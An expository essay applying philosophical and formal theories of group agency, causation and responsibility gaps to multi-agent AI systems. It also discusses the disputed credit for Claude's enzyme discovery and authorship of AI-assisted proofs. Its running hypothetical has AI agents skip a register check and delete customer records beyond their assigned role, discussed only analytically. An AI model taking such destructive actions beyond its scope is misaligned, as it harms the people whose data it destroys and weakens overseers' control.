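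A similar pattern of votes exists for any larger odd number of members. With an even number, a tie on deletion is enough, because the procedure must then accept either both "delete it" and "do not delete it" or neither.

Real groups do reach decisions, so they must give up at least one of the requirements. List and Pettit consider four practical ways to do so, and these would lead to different results for the file.

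| Requirement given up | Example | Result for the file |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The subagents talk until they no longer disagree in this way | Depends on what they come to believe |
| Anonymity | Subagent 1's judgments always prevail | Deleted |
| Systematicity | The subagents vote only on the premises | Deleted |
| Completeness | The group accepts only what all members accept | No decision |

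Talking helps if the members can then be lined up so that, on every proposition, all the supporters stand on one side and all the opponents on the other. If the number of members is odd, the majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, whose judgments are consistent. The three subagents cannot be lined up this way. With subagent 1 in the middle, the only supporter of deletion stands between two opponents, and any other order puts an opponent between the two supporters of one of the premises.

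List and Pettit think a group that requires unanimity would seldom get anything done. This matters less for deletion, because the system can keep a file until its subagents agree. The last three rows of the table use the same votes, so whoever chose the procedure affected what happened to the file at least as much as any subagent that voted.

### Is "the system decided" only shorthand?

*Group Agency and Supervenience* concludes that a rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot generally depend only on its members' judgments on that proposition. It has to depend on their judgments about many propositions at once. So an investigator who learns that two of the three subagents opposed deletion still doesn't know what the system decided. With three premises, the system can reach a conclusion that none of its members holds.

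*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) adds an argument from explanation. List defines an intentional agent as something that has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, or states that function as beliefs and goals, and can act on both. Economists explain the behaviour of firms in these terms, and scholars of international relations do the same for countries. List argues that if we cannot explain what something does without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one. The argument does not cover pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, or workers on strike, who act together without forming an additional agent.

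A sceptic can reply that talk of group agents is shorthand. On this view, which List describes and rejects, "Microsoft intends to increase profits" means only that its managers, board members or shareholders intend this. The simplest version of the view has trouble with the vote with three premises, because the system chose a deletion that no subagent favoured. But the sceptic can instead describe how each subagent voted and the rule by which the software combined the votes. Anyone who knows the votes and the rule can work out the decision.

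*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) makes a related objection to List and Pettit. It argues that even if a group's belief in one proposition often depends on its members' attitudes to other propositions, it does not follow that facts about the group are hard to reduce to facts about individuals. This seems right, because the theorem rules out a translation that takes one proposition at a time, but not one that uses all the votes and the rule for combining them.

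Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, also doubt that the axioms behind the argument naturally describe groups. The axioms may fit a set of subagents better than they fit a human committee, since a programmer can write the voting rule into the software. But an investigator can then read the rule, which makes the sceptic's translation easier.

Even if List is right about group agents, the longer translation is more useful for attribution because it includes the voting rule and so helps readers trace the outcome to the person who chose that rule. Saying only that the system decided leaves that person out.

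### From companies to AI systems

List regards group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with social rather than electronic hardware. If that is right, a system of voting subagents is a mixture of the two, a group whose members are software.

List also notes that members make up a group agent, so its attitudes depend on theirs, whereas the people who design and operate an AI system only influence it from outside. The impossibility theorem therefore has no counterpart for the relation between an AI system and its makers. List thinks he doesn't need one, because a sufficiently autonomous system is a new agent, much as adults are distinct from the parents who shaped them, and parents do not normally answer for what their adult children do. The comparison is loose, though, since a company can rewrite a subagent's instructions overnight, and parents have no such control over their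 adult children.

One reason to recognise group agents is that the responsibility of individuals sometimes seems too small for the harm done. List cites the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but no individual bore legal responsibility that seemed to match the scale of the disaster. List would hold the company responsible as well.

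List would hold members responsible only if they knowingly and willingly carried out the group's action, authorised it, or designed the organisation that produced it. Merely contributing is not enough. In the vote with three premises, the subagents contributed to a deletion that they all opposed, but none of them authorised it. The person who wrote the voting rule had a design role. In the storage case, H carried out the company's action in this sense only if H knew what was on the list. List applies the same three roles to the people around an AI system, such as its operators, owners and designers.

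The philosopher Sven Nyholm holds that what an AI system "does" is often something that people and the system do together, with the people in charge. This view fits the storage case, in which a company made a request, two AI agents prepared a list and a person approved it. It does not settle how much each contributed.

The contributions depend partly on how developers design the system. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe two models. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk. If the user would accept a 50 percent chance of not getting a table at a better restaurant, so would the agent. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developers set or tightly limit its attitude to risk. If A wrote a broad brief because it was copying the company's attitude to risk, that attitude helps to explain the loss of the records, but if A did so because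 of a default setting, the developers' decision helps to explain it.

### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that AI safety researchers lack a good mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. His examples are corporations of departments, states of citizens, and perhaps a single AI model with one part that tends towards helpfulness and another towards avoiding harm. He counts something as a "superagent" when it is useful to explain both the whole and its parts by their beliefs and goals.

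Kulveit wants a theory that describes every level with the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract does not do this, because a contract is not an agent. List and Pettit's theorem has a similar limitation, since its procedures turn the members' judgments into another set of judgments, which has no goals or power to act. Kulveit also wants the theory to describe conflicts between levels, such as a corporation trying to make its employees more loyal, or a superagent that gains agency by taking it from its members.

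A review published with Kulveit's post sketches a simple model of when a group has a purpose. In this model, an agent's decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make that decision the agent's single best option. Suppose two agents each choose heads, tails or the flip of a coin, and both flip. Each may have had a purpose, since an agent that expects the other to exploit any fixed choice does best by flipping. But no goal for the pair would make two flips the single best option, because whatever the goal, some fixed combination of heads and tails would do at least as well. If both agents choose heads, the pair may have the purpose of getting two heads.

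So a system can consist entirely of purposeful agents without having a purpose of its own. In the storage case, A might have been trying to free space, B to finish quickly and H to clear a queue of requests. If so, perhaps no single goal explains what all three did.

### Acts that count as someone else's

When a director signs a contract, the company has bought a building. Causation does not explain this, since a visitor who wrote a name in the same place would have bought nothing. In 1996, the logicians Jones and Sergot proposed that institutions have rules by which some acts count as others. In the notation that Carmo uses to present their idea, the rule is:

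E_a φ ⇒_s E_b ψ

It means that, within institution s, a's bringing about φ counts as a way for b to establish ψ. For example, within the company, H's click on "approve" might count as the company's decision to delete the listed files.

Carmo, who worked on this partly with Olga Pacheco, shows why a plain conditional does not work, although it looks simpler. The conditional would be E_a φ → E_X φ, which means that if member a brings about φ, then group X brings about φ.

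One problem is that outsiders may not accept the group's rules. A gang of Mafia killers might agree that "when one kills, all kill". If one member then kills someone alone, the conditional implies that the whole gang did it, even if the law disagrees. The counts-as rule implies only that the gang *recognises* the killing as its own, written R_X E_X φ. What an institution recognises need not be true, so a court can still reach its own view.

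Members also act for themselves. If a member of the group buys a Fiat, the group has not necessarily bought one. Carmo therefore records the role in which someone acts, writing E_{a:r} φ for "a, acting in role r, brings about φ". A company will probably have to pay for the damage if an administrator crashes a company car while on duty, but not while on holiday.

Organisations usually give the power to represent them to a role rather than a named person, because the people in a role change. The power also has a scope, so a clean-up role might represent the company when deleting temporary files but not when deleting customer records.

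Suppose A writes a brief covering only temporary files, but B has direct access to the storage system and deletes the customer records as well. The company has deleted the temporary files through B, but whether it has deleted the records depends on its rules. Carmo considers two possible rules. One counts everything the holder of a role does as an act in that role, and the other, stricter rule counts only permitted acts. Under the stricter rule, B stepped outside its role when it deleted the records. Under the looser rule, B was still acting in its role, but the records were outside the scope of that role, so the company can still deny having deleted them.

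This makes denial too easy, because a company could add "delete nothing we need" to every brief and then disown every harmful deletion. The firm that hosts the company's files might reasonably use a different rule. In one of Carmo's examples, a person shows the ownership document for a building and then signs a paper selling it, and society treats that person as acting as the owner. By analogy, the host could treat any deletion made with the company's access key as the company's own act.

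The two verdicts do not contradict each other, because the subscript on ⇒ specifies whose rules apply. The act counts as B's alone under the company's rules and as the company's under the host's rules. A court would have its own rules about representatives. The original storage case is simpler. Deleting the records counts as the company's act under its own rules, because the broad brief covered the records and it was H's job to approve lists.

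Duties also need to be assigned. If a football team has a duty to score five goals, each player does not thereby have a duty to score five. Carmo objects that it is also not enough for the duty to fall on some unspecified member, because if nobody fulfils it, there is no way to tell who is responsible. The instruction "the system must check the register" has this problem unless someone assigns the check to a particular role, such as B's.

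### Who found the enzyme system?

People often try to show that a failure was someone else's doing, while several parties may claim a success. Anthropic announced on 23 September, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that agents running its model, Claude, had found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. The company wrote that its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

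News reports describe how the people and agents divided the work. Researchers prompted about 950 agents to search a huge DNA database (Bassi, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, 2026). The agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system*, 2026). One agent then noticed the telltale repeats by eye (Constantin, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, 2026). Anthropic said human scientists did all the laboratory work (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim*, 2026).

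Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had often used Claude in this work, and he suspected that the discovery had drawn on that work, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's answer that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than the company suggested, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

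How much credit the agents deserve depends on what the researchers asked them to do. If they were asked to look for repeats near this type of enzyme, the agent that saw the repeats was following a narrow instruction, but if they were asked for anything unusual, it also had to decide what was worth noticing. The phrase "high-level direction" could describe either request. Anthropic also wrote that it wants agents to "collaborate with humans in every step", which sounds more like Nyholm's shared action than a discovery by Claude.

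The agents may have been more like a search party than a group agent. The one that spotted the repeats might have done so without most of the others, although nobody knew beforehand where to look. All of them ran the same model, so people naturally describe what one agent noticed as Claude's discovery. That description relies on a counts-as rule, and a different rule could equally have credited that single run, the whole search or the company.

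### Who signs a proof?

Mathematicians have to choose between such rules too. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on his personal website that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, working with Claude.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, remain personally responsible for the correctness of their results and refuse authorship to AI systems, as The Next Web reports. Leiden University's account of the declaration (2026) asks both who is responsible for errors and who gets credit for correct results. A natural reason to connect these questions is that readers need an author who can answer for mistakes. A company can answer for them,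 but it is less clear how Claude could.

A byline does not show how much people steered the work. Proofs with the same history could appear under a company's name, a model's name or a mathematician's name, depending on who published them. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematicians to leave behind an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records and to value understanding and judgment more, which would make the byline matter less.

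It is hard to justify a company using one rule for credit and another for blame. If a model's proof counts as the company's work because the company built and ran the model, the same reason applies when the model deletes a customer's records.

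## Who could have prevented the outcome?

Attributing a loss to a whole company or system does not identify which people or agents inside it could have prevented the loss. Many philosophers accept some version of the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt named this the principle of alternate possibilities in a 1969 paper that argued against it. Computer scientists have since turned it into a precise test. An agent is *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if the outcome happened and the agent earlier had a strategy that would have prevented it, whatever the others did. Stit instead depends on what the agent's actual choice guaranteed.

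### Three cases with two parties

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes three cases in which two parties each have two options.

The first case happened to Naumov's uncle. He braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind and broke his neck, though he recovered. In the model, the lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so it would hit the car if the uncle braked and miss it if he drove on, whatever the lorry driver did. In the second case, two factories can each pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do. In the third, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if a clemency board and the state governor both support clemency.

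Suppose that the two parties act at the same moment and the bad outcome happens as follows.

| Case | What happens | Who sees to the outcome? | Who could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | The uncle brakes | The uncle | The uncle |
| Pollution | Both factories pollute | Neither alone | Both |
| Clemency | Board and governor both refuse | Both | Neither |

Either factory in the pollution case could have prevented the bad outcome by refraining, because that outcome requires both parties. In the clemency case, the *good* outcome requires both parties, so neither could have guaranteed it alone. *Diffusion of responsibility* occurs when several agents are counterfactually responsible, and a *responsibility gap* occurs when none is.

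The yellow-light case shows that this kind of responsibility can be very different from blame. The uncle was trying to obey the law. The lorry driver may have been following too closely, but the model does not include a choice about distance.

### Applying the test to the storage case

In the storage case, A, B and H could each have saved the records whatever the others did, so all three are counterfactually responsible. However, stit attributes the loss to H alone.

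Jiang and Naumov warn that diffusion can lead to a "circle of blame". A can point out that B was supposed to check, B that H was supposed to review the list, and H that A's brief was too broad. Including earlier choices adds more parties to blame. The company, for example, could have prevented the loss by never asking anyone to free disk space.

The rescue variant has a gap instead. B could not have guaranteed the records' survival by flagging them, because H might not have confirmed the flag, and H could not confirm a flag that B never raised. The clemency case has the same structure if the board decides first, since the board cannot guarantee clemency and the governor cannot grant it after the board refuses. If B had flagged the records and H had failed to confirm, H would have been counterfactually responsible, so the gap arises only when B fails.

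Whether there is a gap also depends on where the case begins. If A put the records in danger by choosing to give a broad brief, and we include that choice in the case, then A could have prevented the loss and there is no gap.

In the duplicate variant, neither subagent could have saved the records, because the other would still have deleted them. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives a similar example in which two factories each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. If both dump their waste at the same time, neither is counterfactually responsible for the dead fish. It seems wrong that a factory could escape responsibility because its neighbour also dumped enough to kill them.

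### What changes when agents act in order

One way to close a gap is to have the agents act one after another, with each knowing what the earlier ones did. At a road junction, for example, a "give way" sign determines who has to decide last, and so who could have prevented a crash.

Jiang and Naumov illustrate the effect with a salsa competition. Ann, Bob and Charles each have a red, a white and a blue costume, and the rules require a woman and a man from each team to wear the same colour. They forget to coordinate and arrive in three different colours, so the organisers disqualify them.

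| Order of choosing | Who could have prevented this? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody | Gap |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles | Diffusion |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles | Diffusion |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann | One responsible person |

If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her colour, so this order removes the gap but adds diffusion. If she chooses last, neither man can guarantee a match, but she can always match one of them.

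Making agents act in a fixed order can add agents to the list of those responsible but cannot remove any. An action that prevents the outcome whatever the others do still works when everyone acts in order, and an agent that has seen the earlier choices may have a response that is certain to prevent the outcome. A fixed order therefore cannot remove diffusion that exists when everyone acts at once, as in the pollution case. It closes a gap only if, whenever the outcome occurs, some agent could have prevented it after seeing the earlier choices. Neither order achieves this in the clemency case, because whoever goes first can refuse and leave the other unable to prevent the outcome.

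The later agents also need to know what the earlier ones chose. Three subagents that run in sequence without seeing one another's work don't have this information, just as three dancers dressing in separate rooms don't know what the others chose to wear.

### Do clear lines of responsibility require a dictator?

Several theorems connect gaps and diffusion with the power of a single agent. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, study procedures that end in yes or no. They call an agent a dictator at a point in the procedure if, from there, it can guarantee whichever answer it chooses. A procedure is an *elected dictatorship* if every path through it includes a point at which some agent is a dictator, though not necessarily the same agent on every path.

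In one example, a university dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee the result, so none is responsible for it. The dean could have guaranteed either answer by deciding alone, and so is responsible for whatever the committee decides. An orchestrator is in the dean's position when it asks three subagents to vote on a question it could have settled itself.

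Naumov and Tao prove that when everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. An elected dictatorship has no gaps because the dictator on each path could have guaranteed the opposite answer. To see why a procedure without gaps must be an elected dictatorship, we can look at the earliest point on any path where some agent can guarantee at least one answer. If this agent can guarantee yes but not no, it can keep its power to guarantee yes, which prevents everyone else from guaranteeing no. The others can also act so that this agent never becomes able to guarantee no. The procedure could then end in yes without anyone ever having been able to guarantee no, which would be a gap.

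The theorem requires that there be only two possible answers. With a third, such as "maybe", one agent may be able to prevent any particular answer without being able to guarantee any, so there are no gaps and no dictator. The theorem also requires someone to be responsible for *either* answer, including the good one. In the storage case, someone is always responsible when the records are lost, but the case is not an elected dictatorship. If A writes a broad brief and B checks the register, nobody is responsible for the records' survival, because nobody could have guaranteed their loss. A company that cares only about responsibility for losses can therefore avoid gaps without a dictator.

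The result is less exact when agents lack information. Suppose Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob picks one. Bob could have picked the other straw, but he didn't know which was which. Naumov and Tao therefore require a responsible agent to know how to prevent the outcome. Under this stricter test, a procedure has no gaps if every path has an agent that knows how to guarantee both answers, but this condition isn't necessary. It is necessary, though not sufficient, that every path has an agent that can guarantee both answers and knows how to guarantee at least one. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, similarly distinguish "strategic" responsibility, which takes account of what the players knew, from "causal" responsibility, which players can have without knowing it.

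In the storage case, H is still responsible even under the stricter test. H may not have known that the list included customer records, but H knew that rejecting a list prevents the deletion of everything on it.

A second paper by Naumov and Tao, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), covers procedures in which agents take turns and know all earlier choices. Any such procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. If it has only two agents, one of them is a dictator from the start. A procedure with a dictator can still have diffusion, as the American legislative process shows. Congress is a dictator in this model, since it can reject any bill at the start or pass it over a veto. Suppose Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the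 veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure.

In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), Braham and van Hees prove a related theorem for a weaker idea of responsibility. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if they are minimally autonomous, causally contributed to it and had an alternative that was less likely to contribute. Responsibility is *fragmented* when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. For example, a hiring committee has a three-way tie between Ben and Alice, who study social choice, and Charlie, an econometrician, and the chair breaks the tie in Ben's favour. Members who voted for Alice are partly responsible for hiring someone in social choice, and members who voted for Charlie are partly responsible for hiring a man, but neither group is responsible for the other feature.

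Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure without gaps or fragmentation must have a dictator. They treat every feature of an outcome as potentially relevant, including whether the successful candidate is bald. They admit this is demanding, but say their proof does not need every feature. They would rather accept fragmentation than gaps or a dictator.

Some results of this kind do not involve dictators. According to Naumov and Tao, Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte worked out exactly when gaps arise in votes on several criteria, like the votes on premises in the discursive dilemma. They count a member as responsible for a decision if that member did not do their best to avoid it. Gaps can arise only when some criterion sometimes counts for a decision and sometimes against it.

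Suppose three experts vote on whether a farm policy will produce a surplus and whether a surplus is needed, and the policy is approved only if the two answers match. All three vote that it will produce a surplus and that none is needed, so the policy is rejected. Changing one of an expert's two votes could have helped to get the policy approved or rejected, depending on how the others voted. No other way of voting was at least as good for avoiding rejection in every situation and better in some. All three therefore did their best to avoid the rejection, and none is responsible for it.

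### Checking a large workflow

A company might want to check a workflow for gaps and diffusion before using it. This is quick if someone has written out the whole tree of possible choices. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) gives a method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

But the tree may be enormous. The storage case has three yes-or-no choices and eight histories, while a workflow with 30 such choices has more than a billion histories. A designer would instead describe the tree with a compact rule stating which combinations of choices are acceptable. Jiang and Naumov determine how hard the checks are for such descriptions when each agent acts once, in a fixed order.

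| Property to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| No gaps | Π₃-complete |
| No diffusion | Π₂-complete |
| Neither gaps nor diffusion | Π₂-complete |

Each subscript is the number of alternating layers of "for every" and "there is" in a condition. A workflow has no gaps if, *for every* run that goes wrong, *there is* an agent with an alternative action that would have prevented this *for every* combination of later actions. This condition has three layers, while the condition for having no diffusion has only two. "Complete" means the check is among the hardest problems with that number of layers. Testing for both properties at once would normally be as hard as the harder of the two tests, so the last row of the table surprised Jiang and Naumov.

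No known method can check every large workflow in a reasonable time. Adding one more yes-or-no decision can double the number of runs to consider. These are worst-case results, though, and some workflows can be checked without searching through their runs. If the last reviewer can always reject everything and rejection always prevents harm, there can be no gap, because that reviewer could have prevented any harm that occurred. If two agents each have such a veto, there is diffusion whenever harm occurs.

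### Who is responsible for the gap?

When nobody is responsible for a bad outcome, there is a responsibility gap, and someone may be responsible for the gap itself. Shi calls this higher-order responsibility. An agent has *second-order* responsibility if there is a gap and the agent had a strategy that would have guaranteed there was none.

This closes the gap in the clemency case where the board goes first. The board is second-order responsible because, if it had supported clemency, the governor could have guaranteed it and would have been responsible if the execution had still gone ahead. B is second-order responsible in the rescue variant for the same reason, since H could have saved the records if B had raised a flag.

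Shi also closes the clemency gap without using second-order responsibility, by counting agents who are responsible for *seeing to* an outcome. To see to an outcome in Shi's sense, an agent must have been able to guarantee it from the start, kept that ability throughout, and ruled out the last alternative. A board that refuses clemency meets all three conditions.

When only two agents take turns, at least one of them is always responsible for the outcome, either for seeing to it or counterfactually. One of the agents must have ruled out the last alternative to the outcome. If that agent could guarantee the outcome throughout, it is responsible for seeing to it. Otherwise, at some point the other agent could have guaranteed that the outcome would not happen, so the other agent is counterfactually responsible.

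With three agents, the gap can return, as Shi shows with a case from Montana. In 2014, Barry Beach, who was serving 100 years for murder, asked for clemency. The board was expected to refuse and the governor supported him, so legislators introduced a bill to let the governor grant clemency without the board's approval. Suppose the legislature rejects the bill and the board then refuses clemency. The legislature could not have guaranteed Beach's release, because the governor would still have had to agree. The board could not have guaranteed from the start that he would stay in prison, because the legislature might have passed the bill. No one is responsible under either test, but the legislature and the board are both second-order responsible, because each could have handed the decision to the governor. The Montana House actually passed the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted clemency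 that November.

There can also be second-order gaps. If a paper submitted to a conference has no assigned reviewer, the chair may be responsible for the fact that no reviewer is responsible. If the chair falls ill and nobody appoints a replacement, perhaps no one is responsible for that gap either. Shi proves that high enough orders always close the gap, provided the bad outcome was avoidable. At each order, some agent could have avoided part of the remaining gap, so the gap shrinks until none is left. Jiang and Naumov prove in *Higher-Order Responsibility* that if n agents each act once, in sequence, no gap remains after order n. Checking whether order d is enough is Π_{2d+1}-complete, so each further order moves the problem two levels up the polynomial hierarchy.

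They prefer this approach to holding a group responsible. In the rescue variant, B and H together are the smallest group that could have saved the records, so holding the group responsible brings back the circle of blame. By contrast, only B is second-order responsible.

B seems the right agent to identify, but the reason is odd. On this account, B's failing is that it left nobody responsible for the loss. If B had flagged the records and H had ignored the flag, B would have avoided this charge even though the records would still have been lost. Most people would simply criticise B for failing to do its part in saving the records.

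### Is guaranteed prevention too much to ask?

If H confirms 99 of every 100 flags, a flag from B would almost certainly have saved the records. But it would not have guaranteed their survival, so B is not counterfactually responsible for the loss. Small faults can also remove responsibility from everyone. In the original storage case, A, B and H were all responsible. If the deletion tool, T, has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the records without approval, none of them could have guaranteed the records' survival, so none is responsible.

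Frankfurt raised a different objection, using a case in which someone acts entirely by choice while another person waits, ready to force the same act if necessary. The person who acts could not have prevented the outcome but still seems responsible for it. The same situation can easily arise in software, for example if a backup subagent deletes the records whenever the first one does not.

One alternative, used in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024), is to hold the other agents' strategies fixed and check whether an agent had a better strategy that would have avoided the outcome. In the rescue variant, B can be responsible for the loss if H would have confirmed a flag. If H never confirms flags, B is not responsible, and neither is H, because changing H's policy alone would not have prevented the loss. The responsibility gap then returns, and B is excused because of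 H's bad policy.

Braham and van Hees avoid this result by asking whether the agent could have reduced its chance of contributing to the outcome. If B had flagged the records, it would not have contributed to their loss, even if H had ignored the flag. Their test also makes both subagents responsible in the duplicate variant, because each deletion was enough to destroy the records and each subagent could have refrained. They hold people who voted for Ralph Nader in Florida and New Hampshire in 2000 responsible for George W. Bush's victory, because a vote for Al Gore would have been less likely to contribute to it. This holds even though no single voter could have guaranteed Bush's defeat. The test still leaves nobody responsible in some cases, as when two friends forget to agree on a meeting place and go to different ones. If both places were equally likely, neither friend had a better option.

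Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, treat raising the probability of harm as a ground for responsibility separate from causing it. But they do not assign probabilities to other agents' choices, partly because such probabilities are hard to assess objectively and partly because they could provide unwanted excuses. If they were assigned, B could say that flagging was pointless because H was unlikely to respond. These problems are also a reason to keep the demand for a guarantee, which doesn't require predicting what the other agents would have done. Hiller and colleagues also find that some plausible minimum and maximum limits on an individual's contribution are incompatible.

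A more recent proposal allows for both chance and sequences of actions. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. They crash if neither stops. When braking, the first car has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second has a 0.6 chance. Neither brakes, so the crash is certain. If both had braked, the probability of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Mu and Najib divide the difference of 0.88 between the cars using the Shapley value, which averages how much each agent adds to the reduction in probability over every order in which the agents could join the group. The first car gets 0.64 and the second gets 0.24, because the first had a better chance of stopping. Neither car could have guaranteed avoiding a crash if the other drove on, so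 under the all-or-nothing test there would have been a gap.

The same calculation closes the gap in the rescue variant, but the result depends on H's strategy. B and H each get 0.5 if H would have ignored any flag, while B gets 1 and H gets 0 if H would have confirmed one. An investigator would therefore need to know how H would have responded to a flag that B never raised.

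## How much did each link contribute?

In the duplicate variant, neither subagent could have saved the records alone, so neither is counterfactually responsible for their loss. But it would be strange to conclude that the deletions had nothing to do with it. Computer scientists have developed definitions of causation that cover such cases, and measures of how much each cause contributed.

### The storage case as equations

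These definitions use structural causal models, which consist of variables and equations showing how some variables depend on others. In a model of the storage case, each variable is 1 if the statement it stands for is true and 0 if it is false.

```
Listed = Broad AND Skipped
Lost   = Listed AND Approved
```

Broad, Skipped and Approved stand for the choices of A, B and H, and their values come from outside the equations. Listed means the customer records are on B's list. All three choices equal 1 in the actual case, so Listed and Lost also equal 1.

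To find out what would have happened if B had checked, we set Skipped to 0, leave the other choices as they were and recalculate. Listed and Lost both become 0. Such a change is called an intervention, and it affects only the variables that depend on the one changed. If someone restored the records from a backup, Lost would become 0 but Approved would still be 1.

An act passes the "but for" test if changing that act alone would have changed the outcome. A's, B's and H's acts each pass this test.

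### When neither deletion made a difference

In the duplicate variant, the equation is Lost = Deleted1 OR Deleted2. Both deletions happen, and setting either one to 0 leaves Lost at 1, so neither passes the "but for" test.

In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed testing an act under a *contingency*, in which some other variables take different values. If the second subagent had not deleted the records, the first deletion would have made the difference. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out the definition. Slightly simplified, an act is an *actual cause* of an outcome under these conditions:

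1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a contingency under which (a) the outcome would not have happened without the act, and (b) it would have happened with the act, even if we return any variables outside the contingency to their actual values.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

Each deletion in the duplicate variant meets these conditions, so each is an actual cause.

Condition 2(b) matters when one subagent acts a minute before the other. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a standard example with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. To represent the order of the deletions, we add variables for which subagent actually removed the records:

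```
Removed1 = Deleted1
Removed2 = Deleted2 AND NOT Removed1
Lost     = Removed1 OR Removed2
```

The second deletion is decisive only if we suppose that the first subagent did nothing. Condition 2(b) then requires the loss to happen even if we set Removed2 back to its actual value, 0, but in that case there would be no loss. So only the first deletion is a cause, which agrees with stit.

Halpern and Pearl updated their definition of causation in 2005 because the original counted too many things as causes. Suppose that one subagent writes a deletion script, a second never runs it, and a third deletes the records another way. The original definition, unlike the 2005 one, counts writing the script as a cause of the deletion, because the script would have mattered if the second subagent had run it and the third had done nothing.

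Halpern's 2015 version is stricter still, because a contingency may hold variables at their actual values but may not change them. Under this version, the two deletions together are the cause in the duplicate variant, and each is only part of it. Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility uses the original definition, as do the figures for the storage case and its variants.

### Degree of responsibility

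If a candidate wins an election 11–0, every vote for the winner is an actual cause of the victory, as in a 6–5 win. But each voter seems less responsible than in the closer election. Chockler and Halpern measure this with a *degree of responsibility* of 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the act. An act that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

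In a 6–5 vote, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters must switch sides before one voter's switch would change the result, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

| Case | Act or omission | Change needed first | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage case | A's broad brief | None | 1 |
| Storage case | B's skipped check | None | 1 |
| Storage case | H's approval | None | 1 |
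| Duplicate variant | Either deletion | The other subagent does not delete | 1/2 |
| Rescue variant | B does not flag | H is willing to confirm | 1/2 |
| Rescue variant | H does not confirm | B flags | 1/2 |

Under the test of guaranteed prevention, nobody is responsible in the rescue variant. The degree of responsibility avoids this gap because it measures how far each omission was from being decisive. The figures apply only if H would have ignored a flag. If H would have confirmed one, B's omission was decisive on its own and has a degree of 1.

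Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure agrees qualitatively with how people assign responsibility. The measure can also help engineers find weak points before anything goes wrong. Suppose A writes a narrow brief, B checks the register and H rejects the list. Any one of these choices would have saved the records, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the records' survival, and two of the three safeguards could fail without the records being lost. If A writes a narrow brief but B skips the check and H approves the list, A's brief has a degree of 1, and the company is one mistake away from losing the records. Chockler and Halpern therefore recommend designing systems in which no component has a high degree of responsibility for the desired outcome.

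### The numbers are not shares

The degrees add up to 3 in the storage case and to 11/6 in the 11–0 election. They need not add up to 1, because each compares what happened with a situation in which that one act would have been decisive. A's degree of 1 does not reduce B's. This fits Blomberg's view that people do not divide a fixed quantity of blame, but it makes the degrees unsuitable for dividing damages.

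The Shapley value does produce shares, which add up to the part of the risk that the agents could have avoided, as in the example of the two cars at the snowy junction. Mu and Najib call this part the attributable value.

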